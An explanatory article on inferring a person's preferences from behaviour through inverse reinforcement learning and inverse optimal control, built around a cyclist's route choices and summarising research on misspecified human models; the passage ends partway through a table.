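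Benac and colleagues estimate how much information would have to be missing for the decisions to be nearly optimal. Their method first fits one reward function to the recorded observations and freezes it. For each episode, such as one patient's hospital stay, it then finds the smallest adjustments to the reward that make the recorded actions look nearly optimal.

In a simulated navigation task where one hidden variable determined a single left or right turn, the average adjustment had a size of 1.2. The size was 1.1 when one hidden variable determined two turns, and 2.7 when two independent variables determined one turn each. It therefore rose with the amount of hidden information rather than the number of decisions. On intensive-care records of treatment for low blood pressure, the size was 13.7 when the method used only the time, 13.6 when it also used some uninformative measurements, and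 5.6 when it used every recorded variable.

With every variable included, the adjustments also raised the match with the clinicians' actions from 63% to 89%. I put less weight on that increase, because the method fits each patient's adjustments to the same actions used to measure the match. It also assumes that the clinicians were nearly optimal, so a doctor who chose treatments at random would produce large adjustments too. A large adjustment is a good reason to check whether the dataset is missing something, but it doesn't prove that it is.

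### The options the person really had

Suppose the town opens a new path to the cyclist's office that takes 18 minutes and crosses 1 busy junction. Its total is −9 − 2 = −11, compared with −16 for route A. To turn this gap into a prediction, the observer can assume *noisily rational choice*, in which the probability of choosing an option is proportional to the exponential of its value:

P(path rather than A) = e⁻¹¹ / (e⁻¹¹ + e⁻¹⁶) = 1 / (1 + e⁻⁵) ≈ 99.3%

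In fact she never uses the path, because she hasn't heard of it. If an observer assumes that she considered it, and already trusts her weights for minutes and junctions, the only explanation left is that she dislikes the path itself. With a dislike of 5, she would still choose the path over A half the time. For her to choose it less than 1% of the time, the dislike has to be at least 9.6, equivalent to 19 minutes of riding.

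An observer who is still estimating the weights can make an even worse mistake. The path and route B have one junction each, but B takes 8 minutes longer and she keeps choosing it, so she appears to enjoy longer rides. Either way, the planner will never suggest a path that would save her 8 minutes every morning. Recording more rides only makes the observer more confident, because dislike and ignorance lead to the same rides. The observer could distinguish them by telling her about the path.

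*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) studies this kind of error. In the paper's example, a shopper buys expensive peanuts in a flashy packet without noticing a cheaper, larger packet nearby. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both concludes that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

They then simulated a person demonstrating routes across a grid with patches of lava. The person chose the best route from a limited set, while a robot inferred the reward assuming the person had a different set. The table shows how much true reward the robot lost, on average, compared with a robot that knew the right set. A negative loss means the robot with the wrong set did better.

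| Options the robot assumed | Was the best option open to the person? | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Some of the person's options | Yes | 0.04 |
| All of the person's options and some extra | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some missing and some extra | Yes | −0.001 |
| All of the person's options and some extra | No | 0.23 |
| Some missing and some extra | No | 2.06 |

The median loss was zero in every row because the robot's mistake often didn't change its route. The large average in the last row comes from a few very bad cases, the worst with a loss of 24.7. In these cases, the person's choice can be the worst of the options the robot considers, so the robot learns the opposite of what the person wants.

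If the observer's list contains A, B and the new path, the fourth row applies, and the cyclist's choice of B over A is still accurate evidence about junctions. If the observer has overlooked route A, the last row applies, because B is then the worse of the two routes on the list.

Freedman and colleagues suggest erring towards a large set of assumed options, which makes the last row less likely. This would restore route A to the cyclist's assumed options, but it would not remove the unknown path. They drew most of their option sets at random, while real people overlook options for reasons. When they simulated a person who considered only routes ending at the goal, the robot wrongly assumed that the person had also rejected a lava-free route that ended elsewhere, and the loss was 0.67.

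The level of detail in the actions also matters. If the observer treats each turn as a separate action, a ride past 10 forks with two exits each has 1,024 possible routes, though the cyclist has probably considered only three or four. Treating whole routes as the options is coarser and misses changes of mind along the way, but the observer can ask her which routes she knows.

### Dynamics, horizon and discount factor

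The observer also needs to know what would have happened on the routes she didn't take. Suppose the swing bridge on route B opens three mornings in ten and delays her by 10 minutes when it does. Route B then takes 29 minutes on average, and she switches to A. Her choice implies that avoiding 2 junctions is worth at most 9 minutes to her, or 4.5 minutes each, which fits her true figure of 4. An observer who thinks the bridge opens only one morning in ten expects B to take 27 minutes, and wrongly concludes that avoiding a junction is worth at most 3.5 minutes to her.

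The observer can model the bridge as an average delay if she doesn't know when it will open. If she knows its timetable, the observer needs the timetable too, or her choices will look random. If she is wrong about the bridge, the model of her has to include her false belief, even when the observer knows the truth.

Small errors of this kind can have large effects. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describes an agent on a slippery grid. When the agent tries to go right, it is equally likely to move straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right. Suppose one reward function gives 1 for each of these moves, and another gives −1 for the straight move and 2 for each diagonal. Both average 1, so behaviour on the slippery grid can't distinguish them. But on a grid where the agent always moves straight,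 the first function rewards going right and the second penalises it.

Similarly, rewards at different times can cancel, depending on the discount factor. Suppose a reward function gives +99 for entering a side street and −100 one step later. With a discount factor of 0.99, the two cancel exactly, so an observer who assumes 0.99 could add them to the learned reward without changing any predicted choice. If the true factor is 0.95, they add up to 99 − 95 = 4, which is enough to change the best route. Skalse and Abate prove that with any error in the discount factor, however small, a learned reward can rank policies very differently from the true one.

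These are worst cases, and they depend on letting the reward take any value at any step. Skalse and Abate point out that restricting the possible reward functions may rule out such cases, as long as the true one is still allowed. For example, an observer who allows only a weight on minutes and a weight on junctions could never infer the payments of 99 and 100.

A program can imitate an expert better when it assumes the wrong discount factor. In *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2023) had a program learn four simulated grid tasks from an expert whose discount factor was 0.99. The learned policy matched the expert's actions best when the program used a lower factor and so planned less far ahead. A longer horizon makes more policies optimal for some reward function, so more of them can fit a small set of demonstrations by chance. But if the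 horizon is too short, the program can't account for actions whose rewards come later.

To choose the discount factor, Xu and colleagues held back 20% of the data, learned a reward from the rest with each of 20 values, and kept the value whose policy made the fewest errors on the held-back data. This worked almost as well as choosing with full knowledge of the expert's policy.

Xu and colleagues measured how well the program copied the expert's actions in the same environment, while Skalse and Abate measured how well the learned reward ranked all policies. A shortened horizon may therefore be fine for a planner that only has to predict the cyclist's usual rides. If the weights must also work after roadworks, the observer should try to find out how far ahead she plans.

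### Features, and rewards on single steps

The observer needs few rides to estimate weights for just two features, minutes and junctions, but a longer list can represent more preferences. Arora and Doshi describe a project in which researchers inferred an expert pilot's preferences over 24 features and used them to teach a remote-controlled helicopter advanced manoeuvres.

Each feature adds a weight to estimate. Villin and colleagues derive a bound on the squared error in the weights. The bound grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights the demonstrations can inform, and shrinks in proportion to the number of demonstrations. All else being equal, going from 2 features to 24 would take about 12 times as many demonstrations for the same guarantee. With too few features, prediction errors tend to follow a pattern, such as occurring mostly after dark. If there are too many, the weights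 change a lot when the observer re-estimates them from a different half of the rides.

Some preferences can't be expressed by adding up rewards for single steps, whatever the weights. Suppose the cyclist likes variety and wants to ride home by a different route from the one she took that morning. Let x be the reward for a morning route and y the reward for an evening route. Then

(x_A + y_B) + (x_B + y_A) = (x_A + y_A) + (x_B + y_B)

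The left side adds up the two varied days and the right side the two repetitive ones. Because the sums are equal, the varied days can't both score higher than both repetitive days. An observer who sees her take each route half the time, morning and evening, will conclude that she doesn't care which she takes.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, use a similar example in their study of tasks that no reward on single steps can express. Another such task is "always move in the same direction" when the state records only the agent's position. They also generated random tasks, each a set of acceptable policies, in environments with a handful of states and actions. In almost every setting they tried, some tasks had no suitable reward function. Random tasks are not a fair sample of what people want, but the result shows that the problem extends beyond a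 few contrived examples. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) examines three kinds of task that people plausibly care about: those with several objectives, those sensitive to risk, and those that depend on what remains possible, such as always being able to turn back.

A simple remedy in the cyclist's case is to include the morning's route in the state. The reward for the ride home can then depend on that route, though the number of evening states doubles. Including everything she has ever done would allow almost any preference, but Abel and colleagues doubt that a program could learn such a reward, because the number of possible histories grows so quickly with their length.

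### Where the evidence comes from

In a deliberate demonstration, the observer controls much of the set-up and can show the cyclist every route before she chooses and record the conditions she sees. The main drawback is the effort each demonstration takes. Villin and colleagues note that a robot demonstration takes a skilled operator's time, while changing the friction or weight of an object is easy. Their algorithm chooses the conditions under which another demonstration would be most informative. In experiments, it needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than other methods to learn an equally transferable reward. A person who knows that someone is learning from her may also exaggerate to make a point, so the model of her behaviour has to allow for teaching.

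Everyday behaviour is easier to collect than planned demonstrations. Arora and Doshi mention recordings of cars merging onto motorways and of the routes taxi drivers choose. But the observer did not set up these situations and has to work out afterwards what the drivers could see and which options they considered. Unknown options and missing observations are therefore more of a problem with this kind of data.

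People also leave evidence of their preferences in their surroundings. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) describes a robot whose owner, Alice, asks it to go to a door but forgets to tell it not to break a vase on the way. Alice has been moving around the room for some time, and the vase is still intact. If she didn't care about the vase, she would probably have broken it by now, so she probably does care. The room also has a carpet, but it would look the same whether or not she minds walking on it, so the robot can't learn her preference about the carpet this way.

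Their algorithm covers the ways Alice could have acted before the robot arrived, gives more weight to those that fit the present state, and searches for the reward function that makes this state most likely. The inferred reward can include things to do as well as things to avoid. In one test, the robot found two apples in a basket that had started empty and inferred that it should pick apples. In another, a toy train was running and one of two batteries was gone, so the robot inferred that Alice wanted the train to keep running and gave it the remaining battery. Two other methods, which penalised side effects in general, treated using the battery as harmful.

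This kind of inference needs more assumptions than the others because there is no record of any action. Shah and colleagues gave the robot the dynamics, hand-made features and the length of time Alice had been acting. In the battery test, performance fell when the robot assumed she had been acting for 100 steps. The train stops after 10 steps without a new battery, so she would have had to wait until almost the end of that period before putting one in, which didn't fit any reward function well.

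The method also failed when the vase stood far from any sensible route to Alice's goal. She would have left it intact whether or not she cared about it, so the robot gave the vase almost no weight and broke it on the way to the door.

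## Choosing a model of how the person acts

An observer can infer what the cyclist wants from a recorded ride only by assuming something about how her wants determine her route. If she always takes the route she likes best, her choice of route B implies that avoiding a junction is worth at least 3 minutes to her. If she always takes the route she likes least, the same choice implies that it is worth at most 3 minutes. If she follows whoever is in front, the observer can't learn from the ride how much she minds junctions.

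Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, write this assumption as a function D, the person's planning algorithm:

policy = D(world, reward)

The observer has to assume something about D, because every reward fits the behaviour under some D.

### Perfect optimality

The oldest assumption is that the person always takes the best action:

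π(s) = the action a that makes Q(s, a) largest, where Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a now and acting as well as possible afterwards. This model treats every action as optimal. If the cyclist takes B for a year and then takes A once because she is on the phone, the only weights that fit are those that give the two routes exactly equal value. Her choices also show which route she prefers but not how much she prefers it.

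### Noisily rational choice

The usual repair is noisily rational choice, now with a parameter β for how reliably the person picks the better option:

P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′))

With β = 0 the cyclist picks at random, and as β grows her choices get closer to optimal. Route B is better than A by 1 for her, so she takes it on 73% of mornings if β = 1 and on 99.3% if β = 5.

Under this model her mistakes are informative. Suppose she takes B on 73% of ordinary mornings and on 18% of mornings when roadworks add 5 minutes to it. Writing m for her cost per minute and j for her cost per junction,

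β(2j − 6m) = ln(73/27) ≈ 1

β(2j − 11m) = ln(18/82) ≈ −1.5

Subtracting gives βm ≈ 0.5, so βj ≈ 2 and a junction is worth 4 minutes, which is correct. A perfectly optimal cyclist would have taken B on every ordinary morning and A on every morning with roadworks, and the observer would have learned only that a junction is worth between 3 and 5.5 minutes. The scale of the weights remains unknown, because doubling both weights and halving β leaves βm and βj unchanged.

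The model treats every departure from the best action as a random error, and errors that lose more reward are less likely. It cannot represent someone who keeps making the same mistake.

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) lists a third standard model, *maximal causal entropy*. It assumes the person maximises reward plus α times the randomness of her policy. For a single choice, this is the same as noisily rational choice with β = 1/α. Over several steps the two models differ, because here she also values having options later. Suppose one side of a fork leads to a single road and the other to three equally good roads. With α = 1, the side with three roads gains a bonus of ln 3 ≈ 1.1, so the model predicts that the cyclist would ride about 2 extra minutes to reach it. Few cyclists would do this, but the model is popular partly because its mathematics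 is convenient.

### Systematic bias

In *hyperbolic discounting*, a reward at delay d counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, where a larger k means a more impatient person. With k = 1 per day, the person prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, which counts as $55. But they prefer $110 in 31 days, which counts as $3.44, to $100 in 30 days, which counts as $3.23. When the 30th day arrives, they switch to the $100. Someone with an ordinary discount factor would never switch, because the ratio between the two values stays the same as both dates approach.

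Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) built this bias into the inference in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*. In their example, Alice sets off for a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop on the way, and eats there instead, even though another branch of the same shop was nearer to where she started. The table works through the example with invented distances and rewards, and k = 1 per block.

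| Destination | Blocks from start | Full reward | Value at the start | Value at the door of the second shop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest doughnut shop | 3 | 6 | 1.5 | – |
| Second doughnut shop | 4 | 6 | 1.2 | 6 |
| Café, short way | 6 | 14 | 2.0 | 4.7 |
| Café, detour | 7 | 14 | 1.75 | – |

At the start, the café has the highest value, so Alice walks towards it. When she reaches the shop door, the doughnut is worth 6 to her, while the café two blocks further on is worth only 4.7. Evans and colleagues call her a *naive* planner because she didn't foresee this change. Beth has the same preferences but is *sophisticated*. She knows she would stop for a doughnut if she went the short way, so she takes the detour.

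An observer whose model has no such bias cannot explain Alice's path by her preferences. She should have walked two more blocks if she prefers the café, or gone to the nearer branch if she prefers doughnuts. The observer has to attribute both her path and Beth's detour to noise.

The mistake gets worse with more data. In another test, the same person ate doughnuts twice and reached the café once, by the detour. A model that leaves out the bias infers that she prefers doughnuts and treats the café trip as noise. The model of Evans and colleagues, which considers naive and sophisticated planners with various values of k, put the probability that she prefers the café at 59%. Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 54% thought she preferred the café.

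A probability of 59% indicates only weak confidence, and with a margin of 7 points the people may have been evenly split. Their opinion is also a weak standard because Alice is imaginary and has no true preference to check it against. The example is more useful for showing that counting choices can mislead than for showing that this model describes people accurately.

Even if we know that someone discounts hyperbolically, their behaviour generally contains too little information to identify the policy that would be best for them, as Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*.

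Psychologists have described many other biases. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, model several of them, each by changing one part of the Bellman equation.

| Part of the equation | Replacement | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| Probability p of each outcome | pⁿ, rescaled, with n above 1 | Illusion of control: likely outcomes seem certain |
| Probability p of each outcome | p × exp(ω × value of the outcome), rescaled | Optimism if ω is positive, pessimism if negative |
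| Reward r | log(1 + r) for gains, −c log(1 + \|r\|) for losses | Loss aversion when c is large |
| Sum of present and future reward | Roughly, the larger of the two | Judging an experience by its peak |
| Discount factor γ | A smaller γ | Short-sightedness |

### False beliefs about how the world works

When Evans and colleagues didn't say whether Alice knew the neighbourhood, a common explanation for her going to a farther shop was that she hadn't known about the nearer one. Someone with a false belief may still choose very well given what she believes. The observer can keep the formula for noisily rational choice but calculate Q with the probabilities she believes instead of the real ones, which places the error in her expectations about what will happen.

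Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, infer what someone believes by first watching her do tasks whose reward they already know. The programmer could ask the cyclist to spend a week getting to work as fast as possible. If she avoids the swing bridge even when it would be quickest, she probably thinks it opens more often than it does, and the observer can allow for that when interpreting her ordinary rides. Several tasks are necessary, because with only one, the belief that every action leads straight to the goal would explain anything she did.

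On a simulated grid, a standard method learned the wrong reward from a misinformed user when it assumed the user's beliefs were correct. It learned an accurate reward when given estimates of those beliefs. Estimating the beliefs and the reward together worked better than guessing but much worse than estimating the beliefs first.

Reddy and colleagues then had 12 people play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The players often crashed, apparently because they underestimated gravity. The algorithm inferred the physics under which their actions would have made the most sense, which described a slower game than the real one. To assist the players, it then inferred from each key press where the player expected the craft to go, and chose the action that would take it there under the real physics.

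With this help, players landed significantly more often and crashed less. They made 84 actions a minute instead of 18, and their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

The assistance evidently helped, but nobody knows what the players believed about the game's dynamics. Someone who understood gravity perfectly but reacted slowly would also behave as if the game were slower. The assistance also cut the craft's average speed by 30%, which would probably help any beginner. Reddy and colleagues also suggest that people may know the real dynamics but plan with a simpler version because the full one takes too much thought.

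### Limited computation

The simplest model of limited thought is a short horizon: the person adds up the rewards of the next h steps and ignores the rest. In one of Chan and colleagues' grids, a person who looks at most four steps ahead goes to a nearby reward without noticing a larger one further away. An observer who assumes that she saw both concludes that the nearby reward must be almost as good as the larger one.

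Another approach puts a price on thinking. The person maximises

expected reward − α × (departure from a default policy)

The default policy is what she does without thinking, and the departure is a measure of how much information it takes to do something else. Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021), in *Inverse Decision Modeling*, add similar charges for the complexity of a person's beliefs and of interpreting what she observes. For a single choice, the formula above works out as

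P(a) ∝ P₀(a) × exp(Q(a)/α)

where P₀ is the default. Suppose the cyclist used to live somewhere else and still turns towards A nine times in ten when she isn't thinking. With α = 1, her odds of taking B are (0.1/0.9) × e ≈ 0.3, so she takes the route she prefers on only 23% of mornings. An observer who ignores habits would conclude that she prefers A.

### A person who is still learning

The models so far assume that the person's policy stays the same, but a cyclist who has just moved to the town is still finding out which routes she likes. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies two models of such a person.

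In the first, the person is a *no-regret learner*, which means that her average regret per choice shrinks towards zero, whatever method she uses to choose. An observer can learn which action is best by predicting that she will repeat her last one, but can't count on learning more. If she takes B every day, she has no regret whether B is far better than A or exactly as good.

In the second, she makes noisily rational choices based on an estimate of the reward that approaches the truth:

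Pₜ(a) ∝ exp(β R̂ₜ(a))

The observer can assume that the cyclist's way of choosing never changed and still arrive at the right reward, given enough rides. Suppose she picks at random for her first 50 rides and then takes B on 73% of mornings. After 100 rides, she has taken B about 62% of the time, so the observer estimates that B is better by 0.47. After 1,000 rides, the estimate is 0.94, close to the true value of 1.

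This result depends on her still sometimes taking the worse route, because the guarantee weakens as her choice of any option becomes rare. The observer must also know β. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove these results but don't test them on people. They acknowledge that someone who follows the formula exactly would need perfect estimates of every option's value, which real people don't have.

### Learning the model from data

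Since nobody knows which of these models fits a given person, another approach is to try to learn the planning algorithm itself. Shah and colleagues did this with a neural network that takes a map and a reward and produces a policy. Their simulated demonstrators moved around 14 × 14 grids with seven squares that carried rewards or penalties. Some planned perfectly, some were naive or sophisticated hyperbolic discounters, and others were short-sighted, overconfident or underconfident. Each type also had a noisy version.

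In one condition, the network was trained on 7,000 policies with known rewards, then inferred the rewards behind another 1,000. In another condition, with no known rewards, the network was first trained to imitate an optimal planner, then its model of the demonstrator's planning was adjusted together with its estimates of the rewards. The table shows the share of the available reward that an optimal planner collected using the inferred rewards, averaged over the six types of demonstrator.

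| Model of the demonstrator | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Network, assumes perfect optimality | 87% | 47% |
| Network, assumes noisily rational choice | 75% | 85% |
| Network, learned from known rewards | 87% | 92% |
| Network, learned without known rewards | 87% | 86% |
| Exact calculation, assumes near-optimality | 96% | 48% |

On average, learning the planner worked better than assuming one, but the networks were imprecise. When the demonstrator was perfect, exact calculation achieved 98% and the learned planners about 87%. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss was much larger than the benefit of learning the bias.

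The paper's figures support a narrower conclusion. Exact calculation did better than a learned planner when demonstrators acted without noise, even if they were biased, probably because someone who eventually reaches the best square reveals where it is. It did much worse when demonstrators were noisy. Real people are noisy, so the learned planner needs to be compared with an exact model that allows for noise, which the table doesn't include. It was also essential to start the learned planner from a perfect one, because without that step the network that was given no rewards collected only about 3% of the reward.

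### When irrational behaviour reveals more

Chan and colleagues simulated people with different biases in small random environments with 64 possible rewards, and gave the observer the correct model of each bias. For every bias except loss aversion, the observer could infer the reward more accurately at some level of the bias than it could from a perfectly rational person.

A rational person may do the same thing under many different rewards. In a driving simulation with four possible rewards, a driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars whatever the reward was. A driver who planned only three steps ahead swerved off the road to overtake if she cared enough about speed, and merged otherwise. Identifying the reward completely would take 1.39 nats of information. The first driver's behaviour provided 0.004 nats and the second driver's provided 0.70. Similarly, the cyclist's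 occasional trips down the worse route revealed that a junction was worth 4 minutes.

This advantage disappears if the observer has the wrong model. When Chan and colleagues' observer assumed noisily rational choice, it often did worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its initial guess. It usually did better than this when it assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength, or when it confused two kinds of short-sightedness, a fixed horizon and a low discount factor. However, each simulated person had only one bias, while real people have several at once.

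### What a wrong model costs

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) show in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that when actions can take any value in a range, such as a riding speed, even a tiny error in the model of how a person acts can make the inferred reward badly wrong. However small a difference from the assumed model we allow, there is some possible person who differs by no more than that and whose reward the observer would still get badly wrong.

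Suppose the observer records a speed of exactly 18.3 km/h. The cyclist follows the assumed model, except that if she hated junctions to an extreme degree, she would favour speeds extremely close to 18.3 km/h. This range is so narrow that the quirk would hardly change her behaviour overall. But it would make the recorded speed vastly more likely, so the record is strong evidence that she hates junctions, which an observer who doesn't know about the quirk would miss. The example is very contrived, because the quirk has to match the exact speed the observer happened to record.

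Hong and colleagues also prove a more useful result. It requires, roughly, that when someone's weight on a feature rises, an action that has become less attractive never becomes attractive again. Under this condition,

average squared error in the weights ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between the real and assumed policies

The divergence measures how differently the two policies behave in the situations the person meets, and c measures how strongly her behaviour depends on the weights. With c = 1 and a divergence of 0.02, the typical error in the weights is at most √0.04 = 0.2. Because the bound applies to the squared error, halving the bound on the typical error requires reducing the divergence to a quarter.

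The bound can also be too loose to help. Hong and colleagues give a formula for the divergence caused by assuming the wrong discount factor. With two actions, rewards of at most 1, an assumed factor of 0.99 and a true factor of 0.95, the formula allows a divergence of up to 320, so it rules out practically nothing.

Hong and colleagues' experiments were more encouraging. They trained a policy to imitate ten people playing Lunar Lander, then inferred the reward using a series of models that ranged from a near-perfect player to the imitation policy. The error in the inferred reward fell steadily as the model came closer to how the people played. However, the only unknown in the reward was a single number, the position of the landing pad. The proofs also assume that enough data would identify the reward. With many unknown weights, small errors in the model could cause larger errors in the inferred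 reward.

Skalse and Abate study which errors in the model are harmless when data is unlimited. They prove that an error is harmless only if the person behaves exactly as the model predicts for someone with an equivalent reward. Depending on the purpose, equivalent rewards may have to rank all policies in the same order or only agree on which policies are best.

One version of perfect optimality assumes that the person is equally likely to take any of the best actions. This version tolerates no deviation, because two people with the same best policies already behave identically under it.

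The noisily rational model can still rank policies correctly when β is wrong, because someone twice as reliable as assumed looks like someone with doubled weights, and doubling the weights doesn't change the ranking. If the observer only needs the best policy in the same environment, the model can be much less accurate. The person's most frequent action in each situation has to be the best one, but the other frequencies can be almost anything. If a cyclist takes B on 60% of mornings instead of the predicted 73%, the observer will still infer that B is best.

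Maximum causal entropy also tolerates a wrong α, but it can give wrong results for people who make noisily rational choices. Such a person is indifferent between the single road and the three equally good ones. The model predicts that she would favour the three, so an observer who uses it concludes that she dislikes them, by the equivalent of about 2 minutes.

### Good predictions from a wrong objective

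Observers normally check a model by how well it predicts behaviour. Steinhardt and Evans warned in a 2017 essay that this can favour the wrong objective. Suppose someone does a boring task for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which she enjoys boring tasks predicts 99% of her actions correctly. A model that includes the goal but is slightly wrong about how she pursues it may do worse. But if a short cut to the goal appears, the first model wrongly predicts that she will carry on with the boring task.

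They also simulated someone who has nine days to finish a tedious task and finishes it on the last day. The effort has a disutility of 1 for her. After six days, an observer who assumes noisily rational choice is very confident that the result is worth less than 1 to her. When she finishes the task, the estimate returns almost to where it began, because the observer now attributes all her behaviour to noise. An observer who allows for hyperbolic discounting never becomes confident that she doesn't care about the result.

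One reply is that looking more closely at people's behaviour would show that the model is wrong, since people who do a boring task for a purpose do it differently from people who enjoy it. Steinhardt and Evans think this is reasonable but not safe to rely on. They point out that language models that ignored grammatical structure had long predicted text better than models built around it.

Their hardest case is a smoker who would go on smoking even if an effective treatment existed. The theory that he values smoking predicts his behaviour in every situation anyone could test. Most people would still say he is addicted, and that a machine should not offer him cigarettes. They base that judgement on experience of addiction, not on the record of his choices.

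Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, had made a similar argument in 2015 in *The Easy Goal Inference Problem Is Still Hard*. He assumed unlimited data and computing power, and an observer who knows what a person would do in every possible situation. Prediction is then no longer a problem, but a machine meant to do better than the person must also distinguish the behaviour that expresses what she wants from her mistakes. Random noise is a poor model of human mistakes, and a perfect simulation of her mind would reproduce them without showing which actions were mistakes. In his view, modelling the mistakes is the hard part of the problem, and more data doesn't solve it.

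One reply is that not every machine has to do better than the person. Skalse and Abate note that if a machine only has to copy a skilled driver, it hardly matters whether the reward it learns is the driver's own. Another reply is that the model of mistakes need not be exact. Hong and colleagues report results suggesting that an approximate one is often enough, although they don't say where it should come from. It could be learned from tasks with known rewards, where mistakes can be labelled, provided that people go wrong in the same way on other tasks. That is plausible for steering a spacecraft but less so for choosing a career.

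Another reply is to give more weight to choices people make carefully, after taking advice or trying out the options. The route the cyclist picks on Sunday evening with a map may be better evidence than her turn at the fork on Monday. Steinhardt and Evans consider this approach promising but say it remains difficult to turn into a practical and safe algorithm. The approach also assumes that her considered choice is the one that reflects her goal, which is itself a judgement about what counts as a mistake. Christiano's argument therefore still holds for goals as broad as a person's values, but the programmer of a route planner can ask the cyclist which of her rides she regrets.

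### Choosing a model and testing it

The model should depend on what the machine will be used for. If a route planner only has to recommend a cyclist's best route under familiar conditions, a noisily rational model is enough, as long as her most frequent choice is the best one. If the planner has to handle roadworks or correct her mistakes, the programmer should add the biases for which there is some evidence, in a form that includes the noisily rational model as a special case. For example, hyperbolic discounting disappears when its parameter k is 0, so the programmer can estimate k from the data to see whether discounting was needed.

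Rides under changed conditions test a model better than randomly selected rides do. With the weights estimated earlier, βm = 0.5 and βj = 2, the model predicts that she will take each route half the time when route B is delayed by 2 minutes. If she still takes B on 70% of those mornings, noise alone doesn't explain her choices. She may not notice delays that short.

This test would miss a habit of taking B, because a habit multiplies her odds of taking B by the same amount at every delay, exactly as a stronger dislike of junctions would. To detect the habit, the observer needs routes that are new to her. To detect temptation, the observer needs to compare her plans with her actions. If she plans A the night before but turns towards B whenever the bakery there is open, the two disagree in a consistent direction, which noise would not produce.

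When the tests don't show which of two models is better, the programmer can calculate whether the difference matters. Suppose that under one model a junction is as bad for her as 4 extra minutes of travel, and under another, which allows for habit, it is as bad as 3.2. With either model, the recommendation is B on ordinary mornings and A when roadworks delay B by 5 minutes. The recommendations differ only when the delay on B is between 0.4 and 2 minutes, and following the wrong one then leaves her worse off by at most 1.6 minutes.

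## Estimating a cost function from movement

Inverse optimal control uses measurements of movement, such as the cyclist's position as she steers. A sensor can record her position many times in one ride, whereas her choice between two routes gives the observer only one comparison each morning. The observer needs to know the dynamics, which here means how each control changes the state. The observer also chooses the form of the cost function, then tries to find the weights that would give the recorded movement, or trajectory, the lowest cost of any available.

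### A cost function for steering

Let x be the cyclist's distance in centimetres from the line she wants to follow along a cycle path, and let u be the sideways correction she makes in the next half second. If we ignore the time a bicycle takes to turn, her next position is x + u. Her cost at each step is

q x² + r u²

where q measures how much she minds being off the line and r measures how much she minds steering. Because of the squares, being twice as far off is four times as bad.

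Suppose the recordings show that she always applies u = −kx, with k between 0 and 1, so she corrects the same fraction of her error at every step. To find the weights that make this optimal, write the lowest total cost from position x onwards as p x². The Bellman equation is then

p x² = min over u of [ q x² + r u² + p (x + u)² ]

At the best u, a small change in u makes no difference to the total, so r u + p (x + u) = 0. This gives u = −x p / (r + p), and therefore

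k = p / (r + p), or p = r k / (1 − k)

Putting u = −kx back into the Bellman equation gives p = q + r k² + p (1 − k)². Replacing p with r k / (1 − k) and rearranging leaves

q / r = k² / (1 − k)

If she corrects half the error at each step, the ratio is 0.25 / 0.5 = 0.5, so her cost function weights being 1 cm off the line half as heavily as making a 1 cm correction. If she corrects only a fifth, the ratio is 0.04 / 0.8 = 0.05. As with minutes and junctions, the observer can recover only the ratio of the weights.

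The estimated ratio changes proportionally more than the behaviour does. If the rider corrects a fifth instead of a half, her corrections are 2.5 times smaller but the ratio is 10 times smaller. Small measurement errors therefore matter. If k is really 0.5 and the observer measures 0.55, the estimated ratio is 0.67, which is a third too high. For a rider who corrects nearly everything at once, measuring k as 0.95 instead of 0.9 raises the ratio from 8 to 18.

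The formula also holds only if she plans far ahead. If she thinks only about the next step, she minimises r u² + q (x + u)², and correcting half the error implies a ratio of 1 instead of 0.5.

### Two ways to find the weights

Real movements involve several state variables and several candidate costs, so such a simple formula rarely exists. *Inverse Optimal Control with Incomplete Observations* (Jin, Kulić and colleagues, 2018) divides the general methods by whether the observer has to solve the forward problem to estimate the cost.

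Residual methods avoid solving it. On an optimal path, moving any one position slightly can't reduce the total cost. For the cyclist, moving position xₜ changes the cost of being off the line at that moment and the cost of the corrections just before and after it. These changes cancel when

q xₜ = r (uₜ − uₜ₋₁)

If she starts 8 cm off the line and corrects half the error each time, her positions are 8, 4, 2 and 1, and her corrections are −4, −2 and −1. The condition gives 4q = 2r at x = 4 and 2q = r at x = 2, so q/r is 0.5 both times. With real data no ratio satisfies every equation exactly, so the observer chooses the one that leaves the smallest residuals. This takes very little computing, because the weights are the only unknowns in the equations.

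In a nested method, the observer guesses the weights, computes the best movement under them, compares it with the recording, adjusts the weights and repeats. Each guess requires solving a control problem. Berret, Chiovetto and colleagues (2011), in *Evidence for Composite Cost Functions in Arm Movement Planning*, solved about 10,000 such problems to fit the arm movements of 20 people, and testing a single set of weights could take a few minutes. The search can also settle on weights that fit better than similar ones but aren't the best overall, so they restarted it from different initial guesses.

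The extra computing often buys some protection from measurement errors. Suppose a sensor reads the cyclist's second position as 4.4 cm instead of 4.

| Method | Ratio from exact positions | Ratio with one misread position |
|---|---|---|
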